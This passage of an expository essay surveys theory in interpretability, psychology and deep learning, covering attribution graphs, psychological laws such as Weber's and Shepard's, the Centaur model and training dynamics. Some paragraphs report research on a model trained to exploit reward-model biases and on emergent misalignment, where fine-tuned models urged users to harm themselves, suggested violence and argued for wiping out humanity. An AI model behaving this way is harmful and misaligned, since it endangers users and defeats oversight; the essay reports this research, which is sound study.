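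4. They remove the points and arrows that matter least and group features with related meanings by hand.

In their introductory example, the model has to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It might have memorized the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". Other arrows go straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

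The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answers by different steps, like the two machines that multiply. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph's description on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave a word that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The last test is the most convincing because it produced a specific new answer that only makes sense if the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

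In another example, the model was asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This surprised them, because they had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

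The method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Even there, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The corrections in step 2 are gaps that no one can interpret, so an attribution graph is what Machamer and colleagues call a sketch. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain them. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where the company publishes this research, lists further work on attention in 2025 and another way to build the replacement model.

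### A chip whose workings were known

A method for finding mechanisms is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer, so Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried some standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

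Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what happens when part of a brain is damaged. Some transistors were essential to one game but not to the others. These transistors only did some simple job, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to need in the same way, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as some brain cells respond to particular sights, though these transistors had no special role in producing the picture. The methods found real patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

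Studies of networks could mislead in the same way. Suppressing a group of features to see how the answer changes is much like disabling a transistor, and a label such as "Texas" could be as misleading as "Donkey Kong". But the swap from Texas to California is a stronger test than disabling a part, because the replacement features have to do the same job. The chip study doesn't show that mechanisms are impossible to find in networks or brains. A chip is unusual in that the failure of one transistor can stop everything.

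Lindsey and colleagues had one case in which they knew which habit a model had learned but not the circuit that produced it, which made it a less complete test than the chip. Their colleagues had trained the model to have odd habits, including putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model said chocolate. The graph showed only a weak path to this answer from features that represent the biases and stronger paths from features for recipes in general, which suggests that training had also built in the habit directly. Yet suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

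### Full explanations or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. Lindsey and colleagues want to reverse engineer models, partly to check them for deception or hidden goals. They admit that their current methods would very likely miss an important problem, so finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that they had shifted from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to working on specific problems, where they could measure whether a method helped. Earlier that year, they had tried to detect harmful requests with features similar to Anthropic's. The features did worse than a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the network's internal values that researchers fit to examples. Also in December, Leo Gao of OpenAI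 defended the more ambitious aim. He was optimistic partly because researchers can train small networks with nearly all their weights at zero, which makes the circuits much easier to find.

A probe can be very accurate without showing why it works, and that accuracy may be all a company needs to block harmful requests. But an explanation should also help when conditions change. Craver argues this for mechanisms in general, since a model that only summarizes behaviour gives little indication of when that behaviour will stop. Lindsey and colleagues add that researchers have to know what to look for before they can fit a probe, and nobody would have fitted one for "rabbit" at the start of a line without suspecting that the model plans its rhymes. Their examples are good evidence that tracing mechanisms can suggest new ideas, but weaker evidence that anyone could trace a whole model this way,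 since the researchers found enormous complexity even behind simple answers.

### Whether a set of mechanisms is a theory

If researchers traced thousands of circuits, Machamer and colleagues would, under some conditions, accept the result as a theory of neural networks. They point out that biologists often use "theory" for an organized set of mechanism schemata. On this view, the theories of molecular biology are its schemata for copying DNA, making proteins and regulating genes. The schema for making proteins, in which DNA is copied into RNA and RNA determines the protein, applies to nearly all life on Earth, with known exceptions such as viruses that store their genes as RNA. Biologists can also use it to predict the order of a protein's amino acids from the order of bases in a gene.

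That schema has wide scope, gives exact predictions and has known limits, which are three of the four marks of a physical theory. It lacks the fourth, which is derivation from a few principles. Biologists discovered it piece by piece, and it depends on how life happened to evolve.

An attribution graph has much less scope because it describes one model's response to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They have noticed some patterns that might become schemata. For example, the model seems to have a default "can't answer" response, which features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress. If so, the model should invent answers about people whose names are familiar to it but whose work isn't, and the researchers found a case of this when they asked for a paper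 by a particular author. This doesn't show whether other networks contain the same circuit.

In deep learning, even the parts of a mechanism are uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but say that features, unlike cells, are not well defined, and they expect better units to replace the ones they use. Cummins thought psychology had a similar problem, with rival frameworks that explain the same capacity in different terms. Physicists also use more than one model of water, but they use them to answer different questions. They treat water as a continuous fluid to explain waves and as separate molecules to explain evaporation. Cummins expected ordinary research to sort out psychology's rival frameworks eventually, and warned against forcing them together before the evidence justified it.

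Simon and colleagues expect interpretability and learning mechanics to support each other. They hope a mathematical theory of training will identify the variables that matter in large models, which might give interpretability researchers a better reason to choose one kind of feature over another. Hodgkin and Huxley's work is an encouraging precedent for this division of labour. Their equations showed biologists what a channel would have to do, including how steeply it must respond to voltage, more than twenty years before anyone recorded the current through a single channel.

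## What psychology's laws achieve, and why its theories are called weak

Hodgkin and Huxley could write equations for a nerve fibre because they could measure its voltages and currents. Psychologists measure what people notice, choose and do, and they have found a few equations too. Karl Teigen searched the abstracts of about 1.4 million psychology publications from 1900 to 1999 and found only about 22 mentions of laws per 10,000 abstracts. The most cited laws were old, including Weber's (1834) and Fitts's (1954).

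### Weber's law and Fitts's law

Ernst Weber had people compare weights and found that the smallest difference they could notice was proportional to the weight they started with:

ΔI = kI,

where I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the smallest increase a person notices, and k is a constant for each sense. For lifted weights, k is about 0.02. Someone holding 100 grams notices an extra 2 grams, but someone holding a kilogram needs an extra 20. In 1860 Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every just-noticeable step feels equally large, which makes sensation grow with the logarithm of intensity. It takes about 35 steps of 2 percent to get from 100 grams to 200, and the same number to get from one kilogram to two.

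Weber's law fails for very faint stimuli, where people need a proportionally larger change to notice a difference. For pure tones, k also shrinks slowly as the sound gets louder. Fechner's addition is less secure than Weber's law. When S. S. Stevens asked people to rate their sensations with numbers, the ratings fitted a power of the intensity better than a logarithm, and doubling an electric shock made it feel far more than twice as strong.

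Paul Fitts had people tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, as fast as they could without missing. The time for each movement followed

T = a + b log₂(2D/W),

where D is the distance to the middle of the plate, W is its width, and a and b are constants that the experimenter fits to the data. Suppose a is 0.05 seconds and b is 0.1. A plate 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away then takes 0.05 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.45 seconds. Doubling the distance adds a tenth of a second, as does halving the width, and doubling both makes no difference. Software designers use the law to decide how large to make buttons.

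The formula can be derived by supposing that the hand makes a series of corrections, each of which takes the same time and halves the remaining distance. After n corrections the hand is D/2ⁿ from the middle of the plate, and it is on the plate once this is less than W/2, so it needs log₂(2D/W) corrections. But recordings of real movements usually show only one or two corrections, so the derivation describes the hand wrongly even though it gives the right formula. The law breaks down for very large, close targets, where the logarithm can become negative, and for movements that people have to complete in a set time.

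### Shepard's law of generalization

Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound that had come before their food and also at other sounds, especially those of similar pitch. Psychologists call this generalization. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed a law for it that he intended to hold for any intelligent creature.

Shepard's law uses distance on a map where the pairs of stimuli people treat as most alike lie closest together. It can't use physical distance, because people find two notes an octave apart more alike than two notes slightly closer in frequency. A computer makes the map by multidimensional scaling, which uses only the order of the similarities and doesn't assume any particular curve relating similarity to distance. On maps of colours, shapes, speech sounds and Morse code signals, generalization fell off roughly exponentially with distance.

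Shepard and Kannappan summarize Shepard's reason in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and finds it nourishing. Nourishing berries of that kind fill a region of the animal's map that includes this berry, but the animal doesn't know how large the region is or where it ends. How likely is another berry, at distance d from the first, to be in the region too?

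If the map has one dimension, the region is an interval of some length s. An interval shorter than d can't contain both berries. A longer one that contains the eaten berry, with every position equally likely, contains the other with probability (s − d)/s. Averaging over all possible lengths gives

g(d) = ∫ p(s) × (s − d)/s ds, for s from d to infinity,

where p(s) is the probability density of each length. Hong (2024), in *Universal law of generalization (1)*, notes that differentiating twice leaves g″(d) = p(d)/d. This is never negative, so the curve can't get steeper as the distance grows. If the animal assumes as little as possible about the length, then

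p(s) = (2/μ)² × s × e^(−2s/μ) and g(d) = e^(−2d/μ),

where μ is the average length. The factor s is there because a longer interval is more likely to have included the eaten berry.

If the average length is 4, a berry at distance 2 has a 37 percent chance of being nourishing, and one at distance 4 has a 14 percent chance. If the animal knew that the length was exactly 4, the chances would be 50 percent and zero, and they would fall in a straight line with distance. Shepard found that any reasonable spread of lengths gives a curve close to an exponential.

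*Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees follow the law when they generalize about the distance and direction of a landmark. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test with people. It used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each, with 214,200 existing judgments of how similar two pictures were and 390,819 new judgments of how likely two animals, for example, were to share an invented enzyme. An exponential curve accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the similarity of the animals, and a much more flexible curve did hardly any better. For the enzyme judgments about vegetables, the exponential curve accounted for only 20 percent, but those ratings were so noisy that no curve could have done well.

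Marjieh and colleagues had to fit three constants for each set of pictures, and they built their maps from the same judgments they then compared with the curve. The law is therefore little help in predicting how similar two pictures will seem until somebody has collected enough judgments to place them on a map. It also has exceptions. Nosofsky (1988) found that a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve was a better fit than an exponential for data on how people identify and categorize stimuli. Hong lists such curves as a limit of the law when stimuli are very similar or the test comes after a delay. Similarity can also depend on the direction of comparison, which no map can represent. Amos Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

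Shepard's law comes closest of the three to a physical theory, because it has wide scope and Shepard derived it from an argument about what any animal would need to do. But nobody has a theory that explains the laws of Weber, Fitts and Shepard together, the way Newton's laws explain the motion of both pendulums and planets. Cummins, who regards such laws as effects that need explaining, would say that psychologists should look for mechanisms instead.

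### Hull's system

Clark Hull tried to build a theory of this kind in the 1940s. Hull wanted to deduce the behaviour of all mammals from a short list of postulates, much as Newton deduced orbits, and did most of the work with rats. According to one postulate, a habit grows with each reward by a fixed fraction of what remains to be learned. In a late version its strength after N rewards was

H = 1 − 10^(−0.03N),

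which gives half the maximum after ten rewards and three quarters after twenty. Another postulate multiplied habit by drive, so that a well-trained rat that wasn't hungry would do nothing.

The best-known difficulty came from an experiment Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. Some of their rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. Food appeared on the eleventh day, and within a day or two these rats made as few errors as rats that had found food all along. They had evidently learned the maze without rewards. Hull later added a separate term for the size of the reward, which allowed performance to change quickly. But such repairs made the system larger, and its constants came from a few experiments on a few responses.

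Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Hull had "something like 120 laws by the time he gave up". This is probably imprecise, since Hull's books list fewer than twenty postulates, with many theorems derived from them, and Hull was still revising the system shortly before dying in 1952. Minsky concluded that psychology shouldn't try to be like physics, where a page of equations covers an enormous range of events. He and Seymour Papert proposed looking for perhaps a hundred useful ways of thinking, and for whatever in the mind chooses among them.

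### Davidson's argument against strict laws

Hull's failure might only mean that the right postulates are hard to find. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that for beliefs and desires there are no strict laws to find, "strict" meaning without exceptions or hedges. Davidson accepted three claims that seem to contradict one another:

1. Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones.
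2. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
3. No strict law connects mental events with physical ones.

Davidson's solution was that every mental event that has a cause or effect is also a physical event. In his view, a decision to raise an arm is an event in the brain, and the strict law connecting it to the arm's movement describes it in physical terms, without mentioning decisions.

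The third claim rests on how we find out what people think. Someone who takes an umbrella probably believes that it's raining, but only if they also want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help. We can't work out one belief without assuming others, and we choose among the possibilities by trying to interpret the person as mostly reasonable. Physics has no such standard. If there were a strict law that anyone in brain state B believes it's raining, we would have to attribute that belief even to a person in state B whose words and actions made far better sense if they believed the opposite. Davidson thought that we would then no longer be talking about beliefs.

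Davidson's argument leaves much of psychology intact. He thought that people's reasons cause their actions, and he allowed for useful generalizations with exceptions. His argument concerns beliefs, desires and other thoughts, so it has little force against a law about which weights feel heavier. One objection is that the argument proves too little, since geology has no strict laws either, yet rocks can still be studied scientifically. Kim objected that if strict laws include only physical descriptions, an event's being a belief seems to make no difference to what it causes. For anyone who accepts that laws come in degrees, the lack of strict laws matters less than how far those with exceptions hold.

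### Meehl's paradox

Most psychological theories predict that one group will score higher than another, or that two things will go together, without predicting any numbers. Psychologists usually test such a prediction by trying to reject the null hypothesis that there is no difference. If a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, they call the result significant and count it in favour of the theory.

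Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that when psychologists test a theory by trying to reject a null hypothesis, better experiments make the theory easier to confirm, whereas in physics they make it harder. This is because the null hypothesis is almost always false in psychology, where nearly everything about people is at least slightly related to nearly everything else. Meehl and David Lykken had data on 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religion and interest in woodworking, for more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They found that 91 percent of the possible pairs of variables were significantly related.

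Suppose that children who eat breakfast score 0.75 points higher on an IQ test than children who don't, a difference too small to matter. Scores have a standard deviation of 15. The table gives the chance that each of three theories passes its test. The first correctly predicts that the breakfast group will do better. The second is worthless, and its prediction of which group will do better is as likely to be wrong as right. The third makes the kind of prediction a physicist would, that the difference is exactly 3 points, and passes if 3 is within the result's margin of error.

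| Children in each group | Right direction | Coin toss | Exactly 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 49% | about 0% |
| 100,000 | about 100% | 50% | about 0% |

With 100 children in each group, the worthless theory rarely passes, but with 100,000 it passes half the time. At that larger size, the false theory that predicted a specific number has no chance of passing. Meehl compared success in a directional test to correctly forecasting rain on April 17 in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

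Meehl admitted that the argument is less convincing for experiments in which researchers assign people to groups at random, because the treatment might have almost no effect. But he still expected small effects nearly everywhere, since almost anything can slightly change a person's mood or attention.

Weber's, Fitts's and Shepard's laws mostly escape the paradox. Each specifies the shape of a curve, which more precise data can show to be wrong, as happened when Nosofsky found a Gaussian. For other theories, Serlin and Lapsley proposed the good-enough principle in *Rationality in Psychological Research*. Researchers decide beforehand how large a margin matters and test against that instead of exactly zero. If the breakfast theory required a difference of at least two points, larger samples would only make its failure more certain.

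The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to the paper in January 2026, in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*. Gelman agrees with Meehl about the problem but doesn't think psychologists should solve it by building theories like those in physics, because too much is going on in a person's head. He thinks they should keep building the best models they can and replace them as the data show their flaws.

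### Whether psychology has a theory crisis

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many published experiments and failed to get the same results. They first blamed poor statistics and the pressure to publish, and from about 2019 they also blamed weak theories. *Invisible hands and fine calipers* (Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2021) argues that Meehl was right about testing but never told psychologists how to build theories precise enough to test. It recommends writing theories as equations or computer programs.

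Their main example is a well-known theory of panic attacks. A racing heart frightens someone, the fear makes the heart race faster, and the cycle ends in panic. Robinaugh and colleagues write one half of it as

next A = A + α(νT − A),

where A is arousal, T is the threat the person perceives, ν is how strongly threat affects arousal, and α is how quickly arousal responds. If A is 0.2, T is 0.6, α is 0.5 and ν is 1, arousal rises to 0.4 at the next step. A similar equation describes how arousal affects perceived threat.

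The verbal theory doesn't specify whether each of its two effects grows in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve, which leaves four combinations. Robinaugh and colleagues simulated all four, and each behaved differently. After the same jolt of arousal, one version settled at a moderate level of fear, while another produced a sudden surge that died away, as in a panic attack. Whether the theory predicts panic attacks therefore depends on details it leaves out, even though people had been treating it as an explanation of them.

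Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, agrees that equations help people think but argues that they don't solve the underlying problem, which is that the data rule out too few theories. When a prediction succeeds, many other theories would have predicted the same result, and when it fails, researchers can blame the measurements, the participants or some unknown influence and keep the theory. Oude Maatman grants that exact predictions would reduce the number of rival theories, but an equation doesn't specify how to measure its variables. Researchers who define stress as a state of the body can measure it directly with the hormone cortisol and cause it by injecting cortisol, but for those who define it as a feeling, cortisol is at best indirect evidence. Researchers have to settle in words what they mean by stress before an experiment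 can test either theory, and Oude Maatman thinks formal models could make the problem worse if psychologists skip that step.

The panic model has the same gap, since its equations don't specify whether a questionnaire is a good measure of perceived threat. Still, writing the equations is worthwhile, because it let Robinaugh and colleagues find a fault in the verbal theory without collecting any data.

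*There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science* argues that psychology's theories will always fall short of the usual standards for science, because people are too complicated and differ too much from one situation to another. It therefore rejects the word "crisis", which implies something temporary. The paper also recommends more formal models, but doesn't count them as theories. It defends sketchy theories as indispensable because they explain important phenomena and suggest treatments. The panic theory is a fair example, since it led to an effective therapy in which patients learn to see a racing heart as harmless. But decades of weak theories don't prove that psychology's theories must stay weak.

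In *An exploration of physics envy with implications for desiderata of psychology theories*, Trafimow and Fiedler (2024) consider several reasons why psychology's theories seem less anchored in fundamental laws than those of physics. They find it most convincing that physicists reason about idealized worlds, deliberately leaving out things they know to be relevant, as the pendulum formula leaves out the air. They concede that the evidence is scarce, mainly a few telling examples. Psychologists could certainly idealize more, but they can rarely add back what they left out and calculate how much difference it makes, as physicists can with the air.

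Some psychologists now think the field should establish which phenomena are real before trying to explain them. Rubin objects that the two jobs are hard to separate. Psychologists can't call a finding surprising without knowing what existing theories predict, and a tentative explanation often suggests where an effect should and shouldn't appear.

### Centaur and prediction without a theory

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues took a different approach to predicting behaviour, using a language model called Centaur. They made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case written accounts of psychology experiments. The model learned to predict what each participant did next. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that the team used QLoRA, which leaves the original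 parameters as they are and trains a small number of new ones.

The data set contains more than 10 million responses from about 60,000 people in 160 experiments (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the specialized models psychologists had built for particular tasks. An early version of Binz and colleagues' paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but they toned this claim down before publication.

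Pirolli thinks that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also questions the inference that a model which matches people's behaviour shares their mental processes. The machines that multiply in different ways but give the same answers show why this inference is risky. Centaur has wide scope and makes predictions that experiments can prove wrong, which is more than most psychological theories offer. But it has no principles from which to derive those predictions, and nobody can calculate where they will fail. It may be more useful as a benchmark for theories. If Centaur predicts people's choices in some task much better than a theory does, the theory is missing a pattern in the data.

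### The behaviour of language models

Researchers also study the behaviour of language models themselves, which Simon and colleagues compare to psychology. The best-known finding of this work is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples of computer code that contained security flaws but nothing else harmful. In conversations unrelated to programming, GPT-4o then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

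The flawed code alone doesn't explain this, because most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. Other teams have since produced the effect in many different models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow material.

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from its original training text, and that fine-tuning brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides strong evidence for this. The study identified a small set of directions in the model's internal values that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4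 percent.

A related explanation is that behaving badly everywhere is easier for a model to learn than writing bad code but behaving well otherwise, because the narrow behaviour requires learning a rule's limits as well as the rule. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), earlier work found that the broad solution was more stable than the narrow one and had a lower loss. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a further proposal, that networks store features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours.

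Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil character. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each was from the average fine-tuning example in the original model's internal representations. They then fine-tuned the models and had another model score how evil the answers were. Prompts closer to the average tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

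These results count against a character that takes over completely, but they are compatible with one that some prompts bring out more than others. The figure of −0.73 also somewhat overstates the correlation, because it comes from the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, although Li and colleagues found the pattern in many layers. Their evidence against a single direction for misalignment is harder to reconcile with the character explanation. When they identified the direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

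Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to the length of the responses in the training data. Most studies also measure misalignment as a single rate, using a few dozen questions or fewer and another language model to score the answers. Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, with 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Oude Maatman describes the same problem in psychology, where researchers can't test a theory of stress until they agree on what counts as stress.

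Li and colleagues point out that Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. Since then, researchers have learned to predict parts of it. Li and colleagues can rank prompts by risk using only the original model and the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in an artificial set of tasks, that misalignment spreads further from tasks the model had already learned well than from harder ones. But a ranking of prompts doesn't give the rate of misalignment to expect from a new data set, and nobody would have thought to rank them before the accidental discovery. Domingues and colleagues note that the rival explanations make different predictions, but each rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another.

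## The view that deep learning will have a mechanics

Researchers who study emergent misalignment start with finished models, while Simon and colleagues want a theory of the training that produces them. They think such a theory is possible because, although training is very complex, researchers can observe all of it. The paper's first two authors are Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin. Kunin told Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon, that it is "actually kind of surprising that we don't have a theory".

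Physicists have dealt with this sort of complexity before, and *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) gives an example of how their ideas carry over. In a large network, gradient descent should very rarely meet a dip where the loss is still high but every direction leads up. If a network had 100 parameters and each direction were independently as likely to curve up as down, the chance of all 100 curving up would be about one in 10³⁰, and real networks have far more parameters. The number is only an illustration, because the directions in a real network aren't independent, but Giorgio Parisi and other physicists had already analysed similar landscapes for systems of many particles. Ganguli isn't neutral, since he supervised Kunin's doctorate and co-wrote one of the field's best-known papers.

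Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, and real networks behave like them in some respects.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, as a gas does when it contains very many molecules.
3. Some aggregate quantities follow simple formulas, such as the scaling laws that relate a network's loss to its size.
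4. Theorists have worked out how some hyperparameters depend on one another. These are the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers.
5. Networks that differ in design and training data often develop similar internal representations.

Proponents of this view want a theory that describes how training unfolds and makes numerical predictions that experiments can prove wrong. Progress toward this is easiest to judge from theorists' most fully developed results, which concern linear networks, very wide networks, and the curvature of the loss.

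### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps, so it only multiplies and adds. With two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, it turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same function, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that the second layer changes how the network learns.

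Suppose the network has to learn which properties go with which living things. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent components, each with its own strength. Plants and animals differ in many properties, so the component that separates them is stronger than the one that separates robins from canaries, which differ in only a few.

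Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights line up with these components. Each component then develops by itself, and only two numbers matter. One is a, the strength of the connections from the component's inputs to the hidden layer, and the other is b, the strength of those from the hidden layer to its outputs. The network's version of the component has strength s = ab, and the correct strength is s∗. The loss is ½(s∗ − ab)², so gradient descent with very small steps gives

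da/dt = b(s∗ − ab)/τ and db/dt = a(s∗ − ab)/τ,

where τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The product s = ab changes at the rate a × db/dt + b × da/dt, which is (a² + b²)(s∗ − s)/τ. If a and b start out equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2s and

ds/dt = 2s(s∗ − s)/τ.

Ecologists use the same equation, called logistic growth, for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Growth is slow at first because s is small, fastest halfway, and slow again near the end. Starting from s₀, the component reaches half its final strength at

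t = (τ/2s∗) × ln(s∗/s₀ − 1).

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final strength at (τ/8) × ln 3999, or about 1.04τ, and the weaker one at (τ/2) × ln 999, or about 3.45τ. At 1.04τ the weaker component has reached less than 1 percent of its final strength, so the loss falls, stays nearly level for a while and falls again. The network learns the stronger component first because of its depth. In a network with one layer of weights, the equation is ds/dt = (s∗ − s)/τ instead, and both components would reach half their final strength at about 0.69τ.

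These equations also have a symmetry, in that doubling a and halving b leaves the loss unchanged. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that symmetries of this kind in physics imply conserved quantities. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws of physics don't change over time. Here, a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Simon and colleagues report that the same reasoning gives conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, and that ordinary training disturbs them only slightly and in predictable ways.

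Simulations had already shown long plateaus followed by sudden improvements, so the theory explained them afterwards. But the formula also predicted when a network would learn each component, which Saxe and colleagues could test. The derivation assumes that the starting weights line up with the components. They trained linear networks from small random weights, which don't, and the learning curves still came close to the formula. So did those of a nonlinear network on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depended on the task. They also worked out that a very deep network should learn almost as fast as a shallow one if it has the right starting weights, and found a way to choose random weights that achieves this.

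The theory has had mixed results in 2026. In practice, people usually estimate the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes training noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that with this noise, linear networks still learn their components in the same order, but learn each one more slowly. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) tested nonlinear networks that learn to turn random noise into data. These networks learned the clusters in the data one at a time, as the linear theory suggests, but faster than it predicts. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), networks with more than two layers are generally harder to solve, although the extra depth further separates the learning of strong and weak components.

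The order of learning thus seems to carry over to more realistic networks better than the timing does. A linear network also can't tell dogs from cats, or do anything else that requires a nonlinear function. Newton's theory gives the size of the error in the small-angle formula for a pendulum, but nobody has a theory that gives the size of the error from leaving out a network's nonlinear steps.

### Infinitely wide networks

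The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. Theorists found that as the width goes to infinity, a network can behave in two very different ways, depending on how they scale its output.

Suppose the last layer adds up contributions from n hidden neurons, each about 1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, and multiplies the total by a constant c. Before training, most of the contributions cancel, leaving a total of about √n, so setting c = 1/√n gives an output of about 1 at any width. To raise the output by another 1, training has to raise the total by √n, so each contribution needs to change by only 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. In an infinitely wide network, the neurons hardly change and keep responding to the same random features of the input. Theorists call this lazy training.

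If c = 1/n instead, the output starts near zero, and raising it by 1 requires each contribution to change by about 1. However wide the network is, its neurons have to change substantially, so they can learn features that suit the data. Theorists call this rich training. Simon and colleagues compare the two kinds of training to two ways a material deforms. A small force only stretches the material, while a large one also changes its internal structure.

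They also reproduce a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which shows both kinds of training in one small network. The network had 200 hidden neurons and was trained to imitate another network with three. When the researchers multiplied its output by a small number, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions the other network used. When they multiplied the output by a large number, the weights barely changed, although the loss still fell.

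Lazy networks are the easier kind to analyse. When a network takes a gradient step to correct its answer for input x′, its answer for another input x changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Here f is the network's output, and ∇f lists how much the output would change with each parameter. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much learning about one input affects the answer for another. In the one-parameter network described earlier, the output is wx, so K is the product of the two inputs. That network's first step, on the input 2, moved w from 1 to 2.6, which raised the output for 2 by 3.2 and the output for 3 by 4.8. These increases are in the same ratio as K(2, 2) = 4 and K(3, 2) = 6.

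In most networks the kernel changes during training, but in an infinitely wide lazy network it stays fixed. Training then becomes a linear problem, like fitting a straight line to points. Theorists can use the kernel and the structure of the data to calculate how well such a network will do on new examples, and Simon and colleagues report that these predictions are accurate. The theory also helps explain why networks tend to learn simple functions.

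The theory of lazy training fails for networks that learn features, as most useful ones do, and it often overestimates how many examples they need. Language models may come close to lazy training during fine-tuning, but Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that networks often operate far from this limit. Learned features can also generalize worse than fixed ones. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses linear networks to map the conditions in which each generalizes better.

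### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

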